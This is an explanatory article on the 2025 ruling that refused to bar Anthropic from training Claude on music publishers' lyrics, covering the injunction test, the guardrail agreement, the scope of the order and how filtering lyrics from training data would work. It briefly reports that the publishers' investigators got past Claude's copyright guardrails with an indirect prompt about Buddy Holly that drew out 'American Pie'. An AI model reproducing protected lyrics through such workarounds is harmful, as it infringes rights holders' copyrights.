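# The ruling that refused to bar Anthropic from training Claude on music publishers' lyrics

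## The lawsuit and the test for a preliminary injunction

*Concord Music Group v. Anthropic* is a copyright lawsuit in which eight music publishing companies accuse Anthropic, the San Francisco developer of the AI model Claude, of copying their song lyrics to build it. The publishers asked for a preliminary injunction, a court order that restrains a party while a lawsuit is undecided, to bar Anthropic from training future Claude models on those lyrics. Judge Eumi K. Lee of the US District Court for the Northern District of California refused on March 25, 2025, partly because the request covered an enormous and undefined body of songs, far more than the 500 listed in the complaint. Lee also found that the publishers had not shown that training on their lyrics would cause them irreparable harm, meaning harm that money awarded later could not compensate for. Someone who read Engadget's *Anthropic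 might get to use Universal Music Group's lyrics after all* in July 2026 could mistake the ruling for a new one, because the undated page places a partial agreement of January 2025 in "January of this year".

### The parties and the complaint

Six of the eight plaintiffs ("the publishers") belong to Universal Music Group. The other two are Concord Music Group, based in Tennessee, and ABKCO Music of New York. Together, the publishers own or control exclusive rights to millions of musical compositions, according to Barry Sookman (2025), a Canadian copyright lawyer who reproduced long passages of Lee's order on his blog.

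A recorded song has two copyrights, one for the composition (the music and words) and one for the sound recording. Music publishers deal in compositions and record labels deal in recordings, so this lawsuit concerns lyrics as text, and no one in it accuses Claude of copying a performance. The publishers already earn money by licensing that text to lyric websites and to aggregators, which supply lyrics in bulk to other services.

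Anthropic released Claude in January 2023 and Claude 2 that July. Music publishers sued the company three months later. In *Anthropic wins early round in music publishers' AI copyright case*, Brittain reported for Reuters that the lawsuit concerned the lyrics of at least 500 songs, by artists including the Beach Boys, the Rolling Stones and Beyoncé. The publishers object to two kinds of copying. The first is the use of lyrics as training input, which is text that a developer copies and processes to build a model. The second is the copying of lyrics in Claude's output, which is the text it produces in answer to a prompt. The publishers say that when they asked Claude for their songs, it gave back identical or nearly identical lyrics.

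FindLaw's *Concord Music Group, Inc. et al. v. Anthropic PBC*, which reproduces a Tennessee judge's opinion in the case, sets out the publishers' four legal claims. The main one is direct infringement, meaning that Anthropic itself copied the works. Two others would hold Anthropic liable for infringement by its users, and the fourth concerns the removal of copyright management information, such as the names of songwriters and rights holders. The publishers based their motion for an injunction on direct infringement alone. Anthropic argues that copying the works for training is fair use, the US rule that allows some copying without permission, and that it therefore owes no license fee.

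### How lyrics end up in a language model

Claude is a large language model, a program that produces text by repeatedly calculating what is likely to come next. To build one, a developer gathers a vast body of writing and splits it into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The software predicts the token that follows a stretch of text, compares its prediction with the actual token, and adjusts its internal numbers, called parameters, to make the correct token slightly more probable. After a very large number of these steps, the parameters capture how words tend to go together in many kinds of writing.

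Anthropic (2024) stressed in its January brief against the injunction that the finished model stores these parameters and not the training texts. That is a fair description of the technology, but the developer still has to copy the texts to train on them, and the publishers object to that copying whatever Claude later writes. A model can also reproduce some texts from its parameters alone. Anthropic conceded this in the brief but called it unintended, and said it happens particularly with texts that slipped through deduplication, the removal of repeated copies from the data.

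Claude 2's training text came from the public internet, from datasets that Anthropic licensed from other businesses, and from material supplied by crowd workers. Free lyric sites are common on the public internet, so collecting text from it broadly brings in lyrics. Anthropic said that it did not seek lyrics out or give them extra weight, and that lyrics were a tiny share of the data, of which the 500 songs were only a tiny part. It also argued that a general-purpose model needs variety as well as a large amount of text, since a model trained without rap lyrics would give poor answers about rap.

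These statements come from Anthropic, the defendant, and rely heavily on a declaration by its co-founder and chief science officer, Jared Kaplan. The public version of the brief omits the number of tokens. Still, the basic account of how lyrics get into the data is plausible, and it matters for the remedy because, if lyrics are collected as a by-product of collecting the web, keeping particular ones out takes deliberate work.

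### From Nashville to San Jose

The publishers filed the complaint on October 18, 2023, in the federal court for the Middle District of Tennessee, in Nashville. Some summaries wrongly date it to 2024; TorrentFreak's *Anthropic Scores Preliminary Victory in AI-Copyright Clash Against Music Companies*, for example, referred in March 2025 to a complaint filed "last fall". The publishers first moved for a preliminary injunction on November 16, 2023, and six days later Anthropic asked the court to dismiss the case or send it to California.

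Industry groups outside the case took an early interest in the motion. Justia's copy of the docket, *Concord Music Group, Inc. et al v. Anthropic PBC* (2024), shows that the Recording Industry Association of America, the National Music Publishers' Association and four other groups asked to file a brief. NetChoice and Chamber of Progress, which represent technology companies, asked to file one against the injunction.

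The Tennessee court did not rule on the injunction, because Judge Waverly D. Crenshaw Jr. first had to decide whether it had personal jurisdiction, the power to bind Anthropic. Because the company is based elsewhere, that depended on whether it had aimed its conduct at Tennessee. The publishers pointed out that three of Anthropic's 261 employees worked remotely from homes in the state, that three Tennessee businesses used Claude, and that anyone in Tennessee could visit Anthropic's website. They added that Claude could deliver infringing lyrics to users there. Crenshaw thought this last argument amounted to saying that people in Tennessee could use Claude, and he found the others no more convincing.

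On June 24, 2024, he transferred the case to the Northern District of California, where Anthropic has its headquarters, instead of dismissing it. One reason he gave was that the injunction motion was fully briefed and time-sensitive, and nobody would dispute jurisdiction in California. He had little sympathy for the publishers over the delay, writing that they had made a strategic decision to sue a Californian company in Tennessee and had run the risk that came with it.

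The publishers filed a renewed motion on August 1, 2024, according to *Judge Lee denies Concord Music’s motion for preliminary injunction on Anthropic’s training* (2025), a post on Chat GPT Is Eating the World, a blog that tracks AI copyright cases. Lee, who sits in San Jose, heard argument on November 25. Around the turn of the year, the two sides settled the part of the motion about Claude's output through a stipulation, an agreement that the court approves and can enforce. That left only training for her to decide. She issued her 13-page ruling on March 25, 2025, more than sixteen months after the first motion, a long wait for relief that depends on urgency.

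One day later Lee also dismissed the three claims other than direct infringement, but allowed the publishers to plead them again. Loeb & Loeb's *Concord Music Group, Inc. v. Anthropic PBC*, a law firm's summary of both decisions, explains that the publishers had not adequately alleged infringement by any actual third-party user, or any intentional removal of copyright information. Anthropic had not asked her to dismiss the direct infringement claim, so the dispute over training continued. Fortune (2026) reported that the same publishers opened a second case against Anthropic in January 2026, over more than 20,000 works, but the March 2025 ruling is part of the first case only.

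### The four-part test

Federal courts decide motions like this one by a test that the Supreme Court stated in *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008), a dispute about the US Navy's use of sonar in training exercises off southern California. The party asking for the injunction must establish four things:

- It is likely to succeed on the merits, that is, to win the lawsuit in the end.
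- It is likely to suffer irreparable harm if the court does not act before then.
- The balance of hardships (courts also say "equities") tips in its favor.
- An injunction would be in the public interest.

When the case moved from Tennessee to California, it came under a different federal appeals court. *Winter* binds both courts, and Anthropic had quoted the same four-part test in its Tennessee brief.

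Likely success would have been the hard part to judge, because Lee would have had to predict whether training on unlicensed lyrics infringes copyright, which depends mostly on fair use. Syed, in a comment on the case for a George Washington University law site, works through the four fair use factors: the purpose and character of the use, the nature of the copyrighted work, the amount and substantiality of the portion used, and the effect of the use on the potential market for the work or its value. On hardship, Lee would have had to weigh the burden on Anthropic of removing lyrics from its training data against the harm to the publishers of leaving them in. The public interest includes the interests of people outside the lawsuit, such as songwriters and Claude's users.

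Lee did not need to do any of this. A plaintiff has to establish all four parts, so failing any one defeats the motion. Courts often turn to irreparable harm early because it is the reason for acting before trial. If money can repair the injury, the court can wait for a full hearing of the evidence and order payment if the plaintiff wins. In its brief, Anthropic quotes an appeals court on the point that even a high likelihood of success does not justify an injunction without likely irreparable injury. A plaintiff with a strong case who cannot show such injury loses only the early order and can still pursue the case. Once Lee found that the publishers had not shown irreparable harm, she did not address the remaining parts of the test, as Loeb & Loeb and TorrentFreak both note.

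In *Winter*, the Supreme Court required plaintiffs to show that irreparable harm is likely, rejecting a looser standard under which a possibility of harm could be enough. Lee held the publishers to the stricter standard. In a passage that Barry Sookman reproduces, she wrote that an injunction must be "grounded in evidence" and cannot rest on harm that a plaintiff might suffer.

Courts call the preliminary injunction an extraordinary remedy because it restrains a defendant before anyone has proved that it did anything unlawful. The judge relies on sworn declarations and whatever documents the parties have exchanged so far, and that record can be thin. When Anthropic filed its opposition in January 2024, the publishers had begun only eight days earlier to hand over the documents it had requested. A defendant restrained by mistake also loses time and business that it may never get back. For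 these reasons the plaintiff has to make what the cases call a clear showing, and a plaintiff that delays before coming to court weakens its own claim to urgency. Anthropic argued that the publishers had delayed, saying that they had drawn their lyrics out of Claude as early as June 2023 and had told the company nothing until they sued in October.

By Anthropic's count, nearly two dozen lawsuits in early 2024 raised the question of whether developers may train on copyrighted work without a license, and no plaintiff other than the publishers had tried to resolve it through a preliminary injunction. Anthropic inferred that nobody else thought the harm irreparable. That inference is reasonable, but a plaintiff may also skip the motion because it is expensive and hard to win. The publishers argued that waiting for a trial would allow unlicensed training to become entrenched in the industry.

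Lee's objection to the breadth of the request is separate from the four parts of the *Winter* test. A party that disobeys an injunction risks punishment for contempt, so it needs to know from the order what it may not do. A plaintiff that met all four parts would still need to propose terms that the defendant could follow and the court could enforce.

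## What the publishers asked the court to forbid

In their motion, the publishers asked the court to make Anthropic keep its guardrails, the technical measures that are supposed to stop Claude from reproducing protected lyrics. They also asked it to bar Anthropic from using unlicensed copies of their lyrics to train future models. The two sides had settled the guardrail request by the time Lee ruled, so she refused only the training request.

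### From new guardrails to existing ones

In November 2023 the publishers sought broader limits on Claude's output than they did later. Anthropic's Tennessee brief, quoting their motion, said they wanted an order requiring the company "to implement effective guardrails" in the models it then offered. Anthropic already limited the kinds of output Claude could give and had trained the model to recognize and avoid answers that might infringe copyright. The publishers' own expert had recorded Claude refusing, on copyright grounds, to supply the lyrics of "I Will Survive".

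Other prompts got through. Music Business Worldwide's *Music publishers file amended lyrics lawsuit against Anthropic* describes one in which the publishers' investigators asked for a song about the death of Buddy Holly, without naming an existing song, and Claude returned the lyrics of Don McLean's "American Pie".

Anthropic built further guardrails after the publishers sued. Before they filed their motion, Anthropic told them about this work and offered to cooperate on broader measures during the lawsuit. The publishers filed anyway, and Anthropic argued that they were asking for something it had already done. When they renewed the motion in August 2024, they asked only that Anthropic "maintain its already-implemented guardrails". They still doubted how well these worked. A client alert on the case by the law firm Quinn Emanuel (2025) quotes them as saying that the guardrails "appear far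 from perfect".

The change from "implement" to "maintain" made the request easier to grant, because Anthropic would not have had to build anything new, but it also gave Anthropic an argument. Complete Music Update's *Using lyrics without permission has not caused any "irreparable harm"* (2024) reports that Anthropic said the publishers had "effectively conceded" that the guardrails worked and so could not show any continuing harm from output. Anthropic's argument went too far, because a company can withdraw a voluntary measure, and a party relying on an imperfect protection may still want a court to secure it. Still, the publishers would by then have found it hard to prove that Claude's output was doing them urgent harm.

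### The wording on training

The law firm Farella Braun + Martel quotes the key words of the proposed training order in *Injunctive Relief Is Not Yet a Viable Remedy for Copyright Infringement Claims*. The publishers asked the court to bar Anthropic from using copied lyrics, "or portions of lyrics", to any composition "owned or controlled" by them "for future training of Anthropic's AI models". They made an exception for any use they had "expressly authorized" through a license or other written agreement.

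Without the words "portions of lyrics", Anthropic might have claimed to comply by dropping a line from each song. But the text set no minimum length so, read literally, it also covered a chorus quoted in a concert review. Excluding lyric websites from the training data would not remove that kind of quotation.

The phrase "owned or controlled" reflects how music publishing works. Co-writers of a song often sign with different companies, so a publisher may hold only a share of it, and some publishers administer songs they do not own. The publishers claim both kinds of rights. The phrase was not limited to the 500 songs listed in the complaint and could have covered hundreds of thousands.

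The requested order covered only "future training". The publishers assured Lee that they did not want Anthropic "to have to retrain existing models" or "to pull models out of the marketplace". As Farella Braun + Martel note, the publishers also did not ask Anthropic to extract data from systems that it was still developing. These were large concessions, because a model stores parameters and not texts, and the surest way to remove a song's influence is to retrain the model without it, at great expense. In Tennessee, Anthropic had understood the motion to require removing lyrics from the datasets for its unreleased models, and had warned of heavy costs.

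The concessions also weakened the publishers' case in one respect, because Anthropic could have kept selling every version of Claude already trained on their lyrics until the lawsuit ended. The order would not have reduced any harm those models were causing, so the publishers had to show that the next model would cause additional harm.

The exception for licensed use makes clear that the publishers would accept AI training if Anthropic asked permission and paid. Anthropic could have kept the lyrics in its data by agreeing on a price, and the publishers would have had the court order as leverage in that negotiation. They included no exception for fair use, so Anthropic would have had to obey even if Lee later decided that the training had been lawful.

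Mealey's *Parties To Music Publishers' AI Suit Brief Injunction, Motion To Dismiss* (2024) reported that the publishers described the injunction they wanted as narrow. It would have been narrow in the models it covered, but not in the songs.

### The music industry's case for an injunction

Nine trade groups filed a brief supporting the publishers on August 5, 2024, four days after the publishers renewed their motion. The Recording Industry Association of America (RIAA), which represents record labels, and the National Music Publishers' Association led the group, which also included associations of book publishers, news publishers, songwriters, artists and independent labels. The groups disclosed in RIAA's *Amicus Brief in Support of Preliminary Injunction Motion* (2024) that some of the plaintiffs or their affiliates were members of the two lead associations.

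They argued mainly that Anthropic's competitors pay for the kind of material Anthropic takes without paying. Adobe had committed to training its Firefly model only on licensed and public domain material, Google had licensed posts from Reddit, and OpenAI had signed agreements with many news publishers. The groups conceded that OpenAI also seemed to have trained on some unlicensed data. They pointed to music streaming and lyric services, which license millions of songs, as proof that large-scale licensing is practical.

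Anthropic had argued in Tennessee that no developer could license the billions of texts that a general-purpose model needs, and that developers in the known deals might be paying for access to data rather than permission to train. Both points have some force. Adobe's Firefly does a much narrower job than Claude, and a lyric service deals with one kind of text from one industry. But the publishers were asking only about lyrics, and the groups could show that a working system of lyric licenses already existed, even if no one had yet used it to train a model like Claude.

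The groups also denied that an injunction would hold back innovation. They compared passages from Anthropic's brief with arguments by Napster and Grokster, two file-sharing services that had warned courts against stifling new technology and lost their cases. The same federal court granted a preliminary injunction against Napster in 2000, which the groups believed had helped licensed businesses such as Apple's iTunes store grow. They wrote that barring Anthropic from copying "American Pie" would not hamper technology that might one day mitigate climate change or lead to a medical breakthrough.

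The Napster comparison is only partly convincing. Napster's users exchanged whole recordings they might otherwise have bought, whereas the parties in this case disagree about whether training Claude replaces anything the publishers sell. An appeals court also required a narrower injunction against Napster, under which the record companies had to notify it of particular works and files before it had a duty to block them. The publishers' proposed training order had no such notice requirement.

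The groups also cited Anthropic's fundraising as evidence that a ruling would not ruin the company. A week after the publishers sued, Google reportedly agreed to invest up to $2 billion, and by early 2024 investors reportedly valued Anthropic at $18.4 billion. Investors evidently did not expect the lawsuit to ruin Anthropic, but perhaps only because they expected the court to refuse an injunction.

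The groups argued that the court should act before trial because they shared the publishers' concern about entrenchment and because delay would also hurt developers who had paid for their data. This argument was in tension with their evidence about licensing. If other developers pay for training data, a court can use those payments to calculate what Anthropic owes. Music Business Worldwide's *UMG's AI training injunction request shot down by judge in Anthropic lawsuit* reported that Lee later reasoned similarly.

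The law firm Pryor Cashman (2026) wrote that it asked the court in April 2026 to accept a new brief from the RIAA, the National Music Publishers' Association and six other groups. The groups still say that Anthropic is damaging the licensing market, but they now also stress market dilution, the theory that large numbers of AI-written songs lower demand for the human songs used in training.

### The hearing of November 25, 2024

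About ten lawyers for each side attended the hearing. Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Lee holds marathon hearing* (2024), an account by someone in the courtroom, reports that it lasted nearly four hours, which left no time for Anthropic's motion to dismiss.

The first 90 minutes of the hearing covered the scope of the injunction. The two sides were already close to a deal on guardrails and were arguing over a few words. The publishers accepted the existing guardrails but objected to draft language that would let Anthropic "modify" them for new versions of Claude, because it might then weaken them. Anthropic said it would of course keep blocking lyrics. Lee suggested deleting "modify" and referring to the guardrails' effectiveness instead. She hoped the parties would agree on the language so she would not have to issue an injunction on this point.

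She also asked how many songs the order would cover and how anyone would enforce a requirement that guardrails be effective. She asked whether the order would extend to Claude's API, which other companies use to build the model into their own products.

Lee then asked whether the publishers wanted a prohibitory or a mandatory injunction. A prohibitory injunction preserves the status quo during the lawsuit, while a mandatory one compels the defendant to do something new. Courts are much more reluctant to grant a mandatory injunction because it changes the defendant's position before anyone has won. In the federal appeals circuit that includes California, a plaintiff seeking one must show that the law and the facts clearly favor its side, which is difficult when the legal question is as new as this one.

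The guardrail request was prohibitory by this point, since Anthropic only had to leave its existing measures in place. The training request is harder to classify. The publishers worded it as a prohibition, but Anthropic gathered text broadly from the web, so complying would have required it to find the lyrics in that text and remove them. But courts often define the status quo as the last state of affairs before the dispute began. Under that definition, the publishers could argue that they were only asking Anthropic to go back to not using their lyrics.

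There was also some doubt about whether the motion covered models that Anthropic had not yet begun to train. The blogger had the impression that both Anthropic and Lee thought it did not, but was unsure of having heard correctly and had not read the briefs. Excluding those models would be surprising, because Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic, Music Publishers Spar Over AI's Lyrical Intentions* (2024) described the motion as an attempt to block training of future models on the lyrics, and Lee later ruled on that request in March.

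Anthropic had a better argument about timing, which was that a model nobody had trained yet could not be causing an imminent injury. The publishers' concessions strengthened this argument by removing existing models from the request. Still, a company in Anthropic's business was bound to train another model soon. The publishers lacked evidence, however, that the training would injure them in a way that money could not repair. Lee also asked whether lost license fees or statutory damages, a sum per infringed work that requires no proof of actual loss, would be enough to compensate them.

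The rest of the argument was largely about fair use. Anthropic relied on decisions that had allowed copying for a new purpose, including Google's scanning of books to make them searchable. The publishers relied on the *Napster* appeal and on *Andy Warhol Foundation v. Goldsmith* (2023), in which the Supreme Court ruled against the foundation for licensing a Warhol portrait based on a photograph. Lee did not seem to think *Warhol* settled the matter and called the question novel. *Anthropic Agrees to Enforce Copyright Guardrails on New AI Tools* (Levy, 2024) reports that Lee was especially interested in whether Anthropic's intentions, and the intended purpose of its products, should affect the analysis.

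### The agreement on guardrails

Five weeks later, on December 30, 2024, the parties' lawyers signed a stipulation, which Lee approved on January 2, 2025. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Stipulation and [Proposed] Order Regarding Preliminary Injunction Motion* (2025) commits Anthropic to keeping its guardrails on current models and products and to applying guardrails consistent with them to new ones. Anthropic may change how the guardrails work as long as it does not "materially diminish" their efficacy, a condition that resolved the argument about the word "modify".

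If the publishers believe that lyrics are getting through the guardrails, they can notify Anthropic in writing at any time while the case is pending. Anthropic must respond quickly and investigate, and the publishers must cooperate in good faith. Anthropic must then explain in detail when and how it will fix the problem, or state clearly that it will not. Levy describes this as requiring Anthropic's direct intervention, but the terms let the company decline. The publishers can ask Lee to step in on an expedited basis, and she can enforce the agreement. The parties did not set a deadline in days or specify how often a guardrail may fail.

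The complaint procedure covers lyrics to any composition that the publishers own or control, the same open-ended category as in the proposed training order. The category is manageable here because the publishers have to report a problem, and Anthropic can then investigate that specific complaint. Under the training order, Anthropic would have had to identify all the songs itself, in advance.

Universal said that by making the agreement, Anthropic had effectively acknowledged the merits of the claims about output, and the publishers repeated this after they lost the rest of the motion in March. The stipulation contradicts this claim, since it expressly rules out any admission of liability or wrongdoing. An Anthropic spokesperson, quoted in PYMNTS's *Anthropic reaches agreement with music publishers over AI copyright dispute*, said that the company had not designed Claude for copyright infringement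 and that the agreement fitted its existing priorities.

The agreement gave the publishers what they had asked for on output, but it also took their most vivid evidence out of the motion. Anyone can compare Claude's answer with the lyrics of "American Pie" and see the copying, but training happens inside a company's computers and leaves the publishers with nothing comparable to show a judge. In the passages that Barry Sookman reproduces, Lee found that the publishers' claims of reputational harm were largely about Claude's output, which the parties had already dealt with. Still, the publishers probably lost little by signing, because Anthropic would otherwise have argued that its guardrails were already preventing the harm they complained of.

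The stipulation settled only what Anthropic had to do while the case was pending, so the publishers could still seek damages over Claude's output. On the day Lee denied the injunction, Magistrate Judge Susan van Keulen ordered Anthropic to hand over a statistically significant sample of users' prompts and Claude's answers from September 2023 to March 2024. In their July 2026 amended complaint, the publishers say that the word "lyric" appeared in more than 170,000 records from nine days of September 2023. Some of those records must come from people who wanted help with their own songs.

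Infobae's *Un juez de California decidirá si Anthropic puede usar letras de canciones* (2026) reports that Anthropic analyzed 5 million conversations from a six-month period. The company found that the publishers or their representatives made more than 83% of the requests that led Claude to reproduce lyrics from the songs in the lawsuit. This supports Anthropic's claim that ordinary users seldom ask Claude for these lyrics. But in January 2024 the company had told the Tennessee court that there was no evidence that anyone except the publishers and their agents had obtained them, and by its own figure, up to 17% of the requests that produced lyrics could have come from other people.

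## Which songs the order would have covered, and how Anthropic could have complied

Before turning to harm, Lee examined the scope of the training order and could not determine its limits. Exhibit A to the complaint lists 500 songs, but Lee called the list "illustrative and non-exhaustive", according to TechTarget's *Anthropic's early lawsuit win pushes courts forward on fair use*. The publishers wanted the order to cover their entire catalogs, and their lawyer could not tell her how many songs that was.

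### 500 songs and an unknown number of others

Music Business Worldwide estimated that the order could have covered hundreds of thousands of songs, while Anthropic's Tennessee brief referred to millions. Even if the total were 300,000, the songs named in the complaint would be only one in 600.

The number also keeps changing. Songwriters under contract deliver new songs, publishers buy and sell catalogs, and US copyright law lets many songwriters take their rights back after 35 years. Gizmodo's *Music Publishers Say They’re ‘Very Confident’ in Case Against Anthropic* quotes Lee's objection that the order would also cover an "unknowable universe of songs" that the publishers might acquire while it was in force. The publishers proposed to "update" the list themselves, adding and removing songs as necessary. Lee found that they had offered Anthropic no "concrete or definitive way" to tell what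 the order prohibited or how to comply with it.

Lee had already raised this problem with the publishers, and she wrote that they "did not squarely respond" to her concern about managing such an order, according to Complete Music Update's *Music publishers' lawsuit against Anthropic cut down by the judge* (2025). She found "no manageable process" for it, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Beats Publishers' Injunction Bid in AI Music Suit* (2025).

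Lee also doubted that she could protect songs that the publishers had not shown to be theirs. In a passage that Barry Sookman quotes, she wrote that a court lacks "unfettered discretion" to issue an injunction that may be too broad because it covers such songs. A copyright plaintiff normally has to prove that it owns each work it sues over. Anthropic could investigate and contest the ownership of the 500 listed songs, but for the rest it had only the publishers' claim of ownership.

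In its Tennessee brief, Anthropic had also argued that the publishers had never accused it of infringing any song outside the list, and had not shown that those songs were registered with the US Copyright Office. A work generally must be registered before a plaintiff can sue over it.

Two appeals court rulings weaken the argument about registration. In *Perfect 10 v. Amazon* (2007), the federal appeals court that covers California held that once a copyright case is properly before a judge, the judge may protect unregistered works too. In *Walt Disney v. Powell* (1990), the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., approved of injunctions covering a plaintiff's other works where the defendant has a history of infringement and is likely to infringe again. But Disney had already won its case, while the publishers had yet to prove that Anthropic had infringed anything, and Anthropic's fair use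 defense was still undecided.

### Specific enough to obey, and fitted to the harm

Lee's concern about clarity matches Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 65(d), which requires every injunction to state its terms specifically and describe in reasonable detail what the defendant must do or stop doing. The judge must put that description in the order itself, not refer to the complaint or another document.

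The appeals court that covers California applied this rule in *Columbia Pictures Industries v. Fung* (2013), a case about a website that helped people find pirated films. The trial judge had barred its operator from labeling or organizing files with terms "widely known to be associated with copyright infringement". The order gave some examples, but the appeals court saw no way for a reader to tell which other terms it covered. The court limited the ban to the terms the order named, and noted that the film studios could return to the trial judge with proof and ask for more terms to be added.

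The publishers could have proposed something similar, with a fixed list and additions that Lee would approve. Under their own proposal, they would have changed the list themselves.

An order can list what it covers and still be vague about what it requires. One order told a university to "preserve" its women's beach volleyball, bowling and golf teams, along with all its other women's varsity teams. The Fifth Circuit, which hears federal appeals from Texas, agreed with the university that this was not specific enough. The publishers' proposed ban on "using" lyrics "for future training" raises similar questions. To filter out a song, Anthropic's software has to copy the web page, read it and compare it with the lyrics. A careful order would say that this does not count as using the lyrics.

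An injunction must also fit the harm the plaintiff alleges. Anthropic took this principle from Wright's opinion in *Lamb-Weston, Inc. v. McCain Foods, Ltd.* (1991), a dispute between two potato companies over the technology for making curlicue french fries. Lamb-Weston accused McCain of misappropriating its trade secrets and won an order barring McCain from selling the fries anywhere in the world for eight months. McCain wanted the ban limited to the few countries where Lamb-Weston sold its own fries.

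The court stated the principle that Anthropic relied on, but it upheld the worldwide ban. It reasoned that the secrets had given McCain an unfair head start, which McCain could use to shut Lamb-Weston out of new markets.

The publishers could have used this reasoning to argue that a single practice affected their whole catalogs, since Anthropic collected lyrics from the web without regard to who owned them. But Lamb-Weston had already shown that it would probably prove the misappropriation, and the secrets all concerned one manufacturing process. Each song is a separate copyright, with its own owners and licenses. To justify an order covering all of them, the publishers would have needed evidence about the catalogs as a whole, or at least a reliable way to confirm what they contained.

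### Would notices have solved the problem?

The notices that record companies had to send Napster offered a template. In *A&M Records v. Napster* (2001), the appeals court agreed that Napster should face an injunction but found the trial judge's version too broad because it made the company entirely responsible for keeping the plaintiffs' music off its system.

*A&M Records, Inc. v. Napster, Inc.* (Beezer, 2002), the second appeal, describes the notices record companies sent to Napster. For each work, the company gave the performer's name, the title, a certificate of ownership and the name of at least one file on Napster's index that contained it. Napster then had to keep searching the index and block every file containing that work. Both sides had to take reasonable steps to find misspelled titles and other variations.

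Both sides appealed. The record companies did not want to supply file names, and Napster argued that its duty to search was too vague under Rule 65(d). The court rejected both arguments and said it would not overturn an injunction for vagueness unless the terms had "no reasonably specific meaning". A defendant can therefore have a duty to search for copies nobody has pointed out, provided it knows which works to search for.

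The Napster court's reason for requiring notice does not apply to Anthropic. Napster's users did the copying, and the company's liability for contributing to it depended partly on what it knew. The publishers accuse Anthropic of copying lyrics itself, and a company can infringe copyright directly without knowing it. The publishers could fairly argue that they had no legal duty to notify Anthropic of each song.

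The publishers could still have offered to provide a numbered list of songs, with certificates and lyrics attached. Lee could then have seen how many songs the order covered on any given day, and she would have had some evidence of ownership. Anthropic would have known which lyrics to look for. Newly acquired songs would have come under the order only after the publishers added them to the list. I expect this would have met most of Lee's objections about clarity, though the publishers would still have had to justify protecting songs outside the complaint.

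Timing would have been harder to handle. Napster could remove an entry from its index whenever a notice arrived, but Anthropic would have had to remove a song from its data before training on it. A notice that arrived halfway through a training run could have forced the company to violate the order or start again. A workable order would have needed a cutoff date for each model, with later notices applying only to the next one.

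The Napster case also shows how much supervision even a clear order can require. The trial judge held several hearings, demanded regular reports and appointed a technical adviser. After three months she was still dissatisfied and ordered Napster to disable file transfers. Its first filter had relied on file names, which users could alter. Napster replaced it with one that recognized the audio, but the judge kept the service shut because songs were still getting through. She wanted no infringement of the listed works, and the appeals court upheld her decision.

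### Compliance, step by step

If Lee had granted the order, Anthropic would have started by getting a list of titles. This had proved difficult in 2023, when Anthropic offered to build guardrails covering the 500 songs and anything else the publishers claimed to own. The publishers replied that a complete list would be difficult to produce because it was "constantly being updated", then directed Anthropic to a public list of titles. But different songs can have the same title. Beyoncé's "Halo", one of the songs in the dispute, shares its name with a Depeche Mode song and a series of video games. A usable list would also need the names of the writers and performers.

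Anthropic would then have needed the lyrics themselves, which the public list did not include. The publishers license lyrics to websites and aggregators, so they probably had most of them in digital form already. They could have supplied accurate copies more easily than Anthropic could have collected them from the same free websites it was supposed to filter out.

Once it had the lyrics, Anthropic could search its training data for them. One standard method divides each lyric into overlapping runs of, say, eight words, then flags pages that contain enough of a lyric's runs. A 300-word lyric has 293 runs, if we ignore repeated lines. Websites often disagree about a song's wording, but one wrong word affects at most eight runs, so a copy with ten wrong words would still match at least 213 of the 293.

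Developers already use similar methods to remove duplicate web pages. They often estimate a measure called Jaccard similarity, which for two texts *A* and *B* is the number of runs they share divided by the number of different runs in the two combined:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

This works well for two copies of the same page, but it can miss a song inside a longer text. For example, an 1,800-word article that prints all 300 words of a lyric has 1,793 runs and shares 293 with the lyric, so the similarity is 293 / 1,793, or about 0.16. Deduplication software commonly looks for a value of 0.7 or more. To detect the lyric, Anthropic would instead have to divide the 293 shared runs by the lyric's own total of 293 runs, which gives 1, a complete match. It could not simply rerun its deduplication software, but it would not have to invent a new method.

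Blocking lyric websites would remove many copies with little effort before this search began. It would also remove lyrics that belong to other publishers or are in the public domain. The order did not require Anthropic to remove those, and Anthropic would have wanted to keep them for variety. Other copies would remain in fan forums, reviews and datasets that Anthropic obtains from outside organizations.

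Short quotations are harder to handle because the proposed order covered even "portions of lyrics". Many songs contain phrases common in ordinary conversation, so a filter that removed every match would discard a lot of unrelated text. Anthropic would have to choose a cutoff, such as two consecutive lines, without knowing whether Lee would accept it.

Research on memorization suggests that no cutoff is obviously right. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025), Ken Ziyu Liu and colleagues removed texts from a model's training data and retrained it. The new model could still complete some of them word for word, partly because near-copies and shorter overlapping passages remained in the data. An order could sensibly require Anthropic to run a particular filter, but requiring the next Claude to be unable to reproduce any of the lyrics would be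 much riskier.

The proposed order could have prohibited Anthropic from training on jointly owned songs that it had properly licensed. Under US law, one co-owner of a copyright can usually grant a nonexclusive license without asking the others, as long as it shares the proceeds. Anthropic might therefore get valid permission from a co-owner outside the lawsuit, but the order made an exception only for uses authorized by the publishers who sued.

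Finally, Anthropic would have to repeat the process as the list changed. The table illustrates how the work grows with the number of songs. It uses round numbers chosen for the example, not Anthropic's actual data: each lyric has 300 words (about 400 tokens) and appears on 50 web pages, the training data contains 10 trillion tokens, and a person needs 15 minutes to check a song's ownership and wording.

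| | 500 songs | 300,000 songs |
|---|---|---|
| Eight-word runs to search for | 146,500 | 87.9 million |
| Pages containing a full copy | 25,000 | 15 million |
| Share of training data taken up by these copies | 0.0001% | 0.06% |
| Time needed to check the songs | 125 hours | 75,000 hours |
| Changes a year, if 5% of the catalog changes | None, if the list is fixed | 15,000 |

The computing looks manageable even for the larger catalog. A computer can store a short numerical code for each of the 87.9 million runs in less than a gigabyte of memory, and it has to read through the training data once in either case. But one person would need about three weeks to check 500 songs and more than 37 years of full-time work to check 300,000. The publishers could greatly reduce that work by supplying reliable records, which is a good reason to make them responsible for the list.

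Published research also suggests that searches on this scale are feasible. The Allen Institute for AI's OLMoTrace (2025) compares a model's answers with its full training data, which runs to trillions of tokens, and finds word-for-word matches within seconds. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues filtered material related to biological threats out of a model's training data. They used a list of keywords to find suspicious documents, then ran a more sophisticated program on only those. The filtering used less than 1% as much computing as the training.

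In August 2025, Anthropic researchers described similar work, in which they filtered information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons out of training data while preserving the model's harmless abilities. Such filtering removes subjects rather than particular works, so it does not show how many lyrics a filter would miss. Still, finding a known text is in some ways easier than deciding whether a document contains dangerous information.

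### Was compliance "virtually impossible"?

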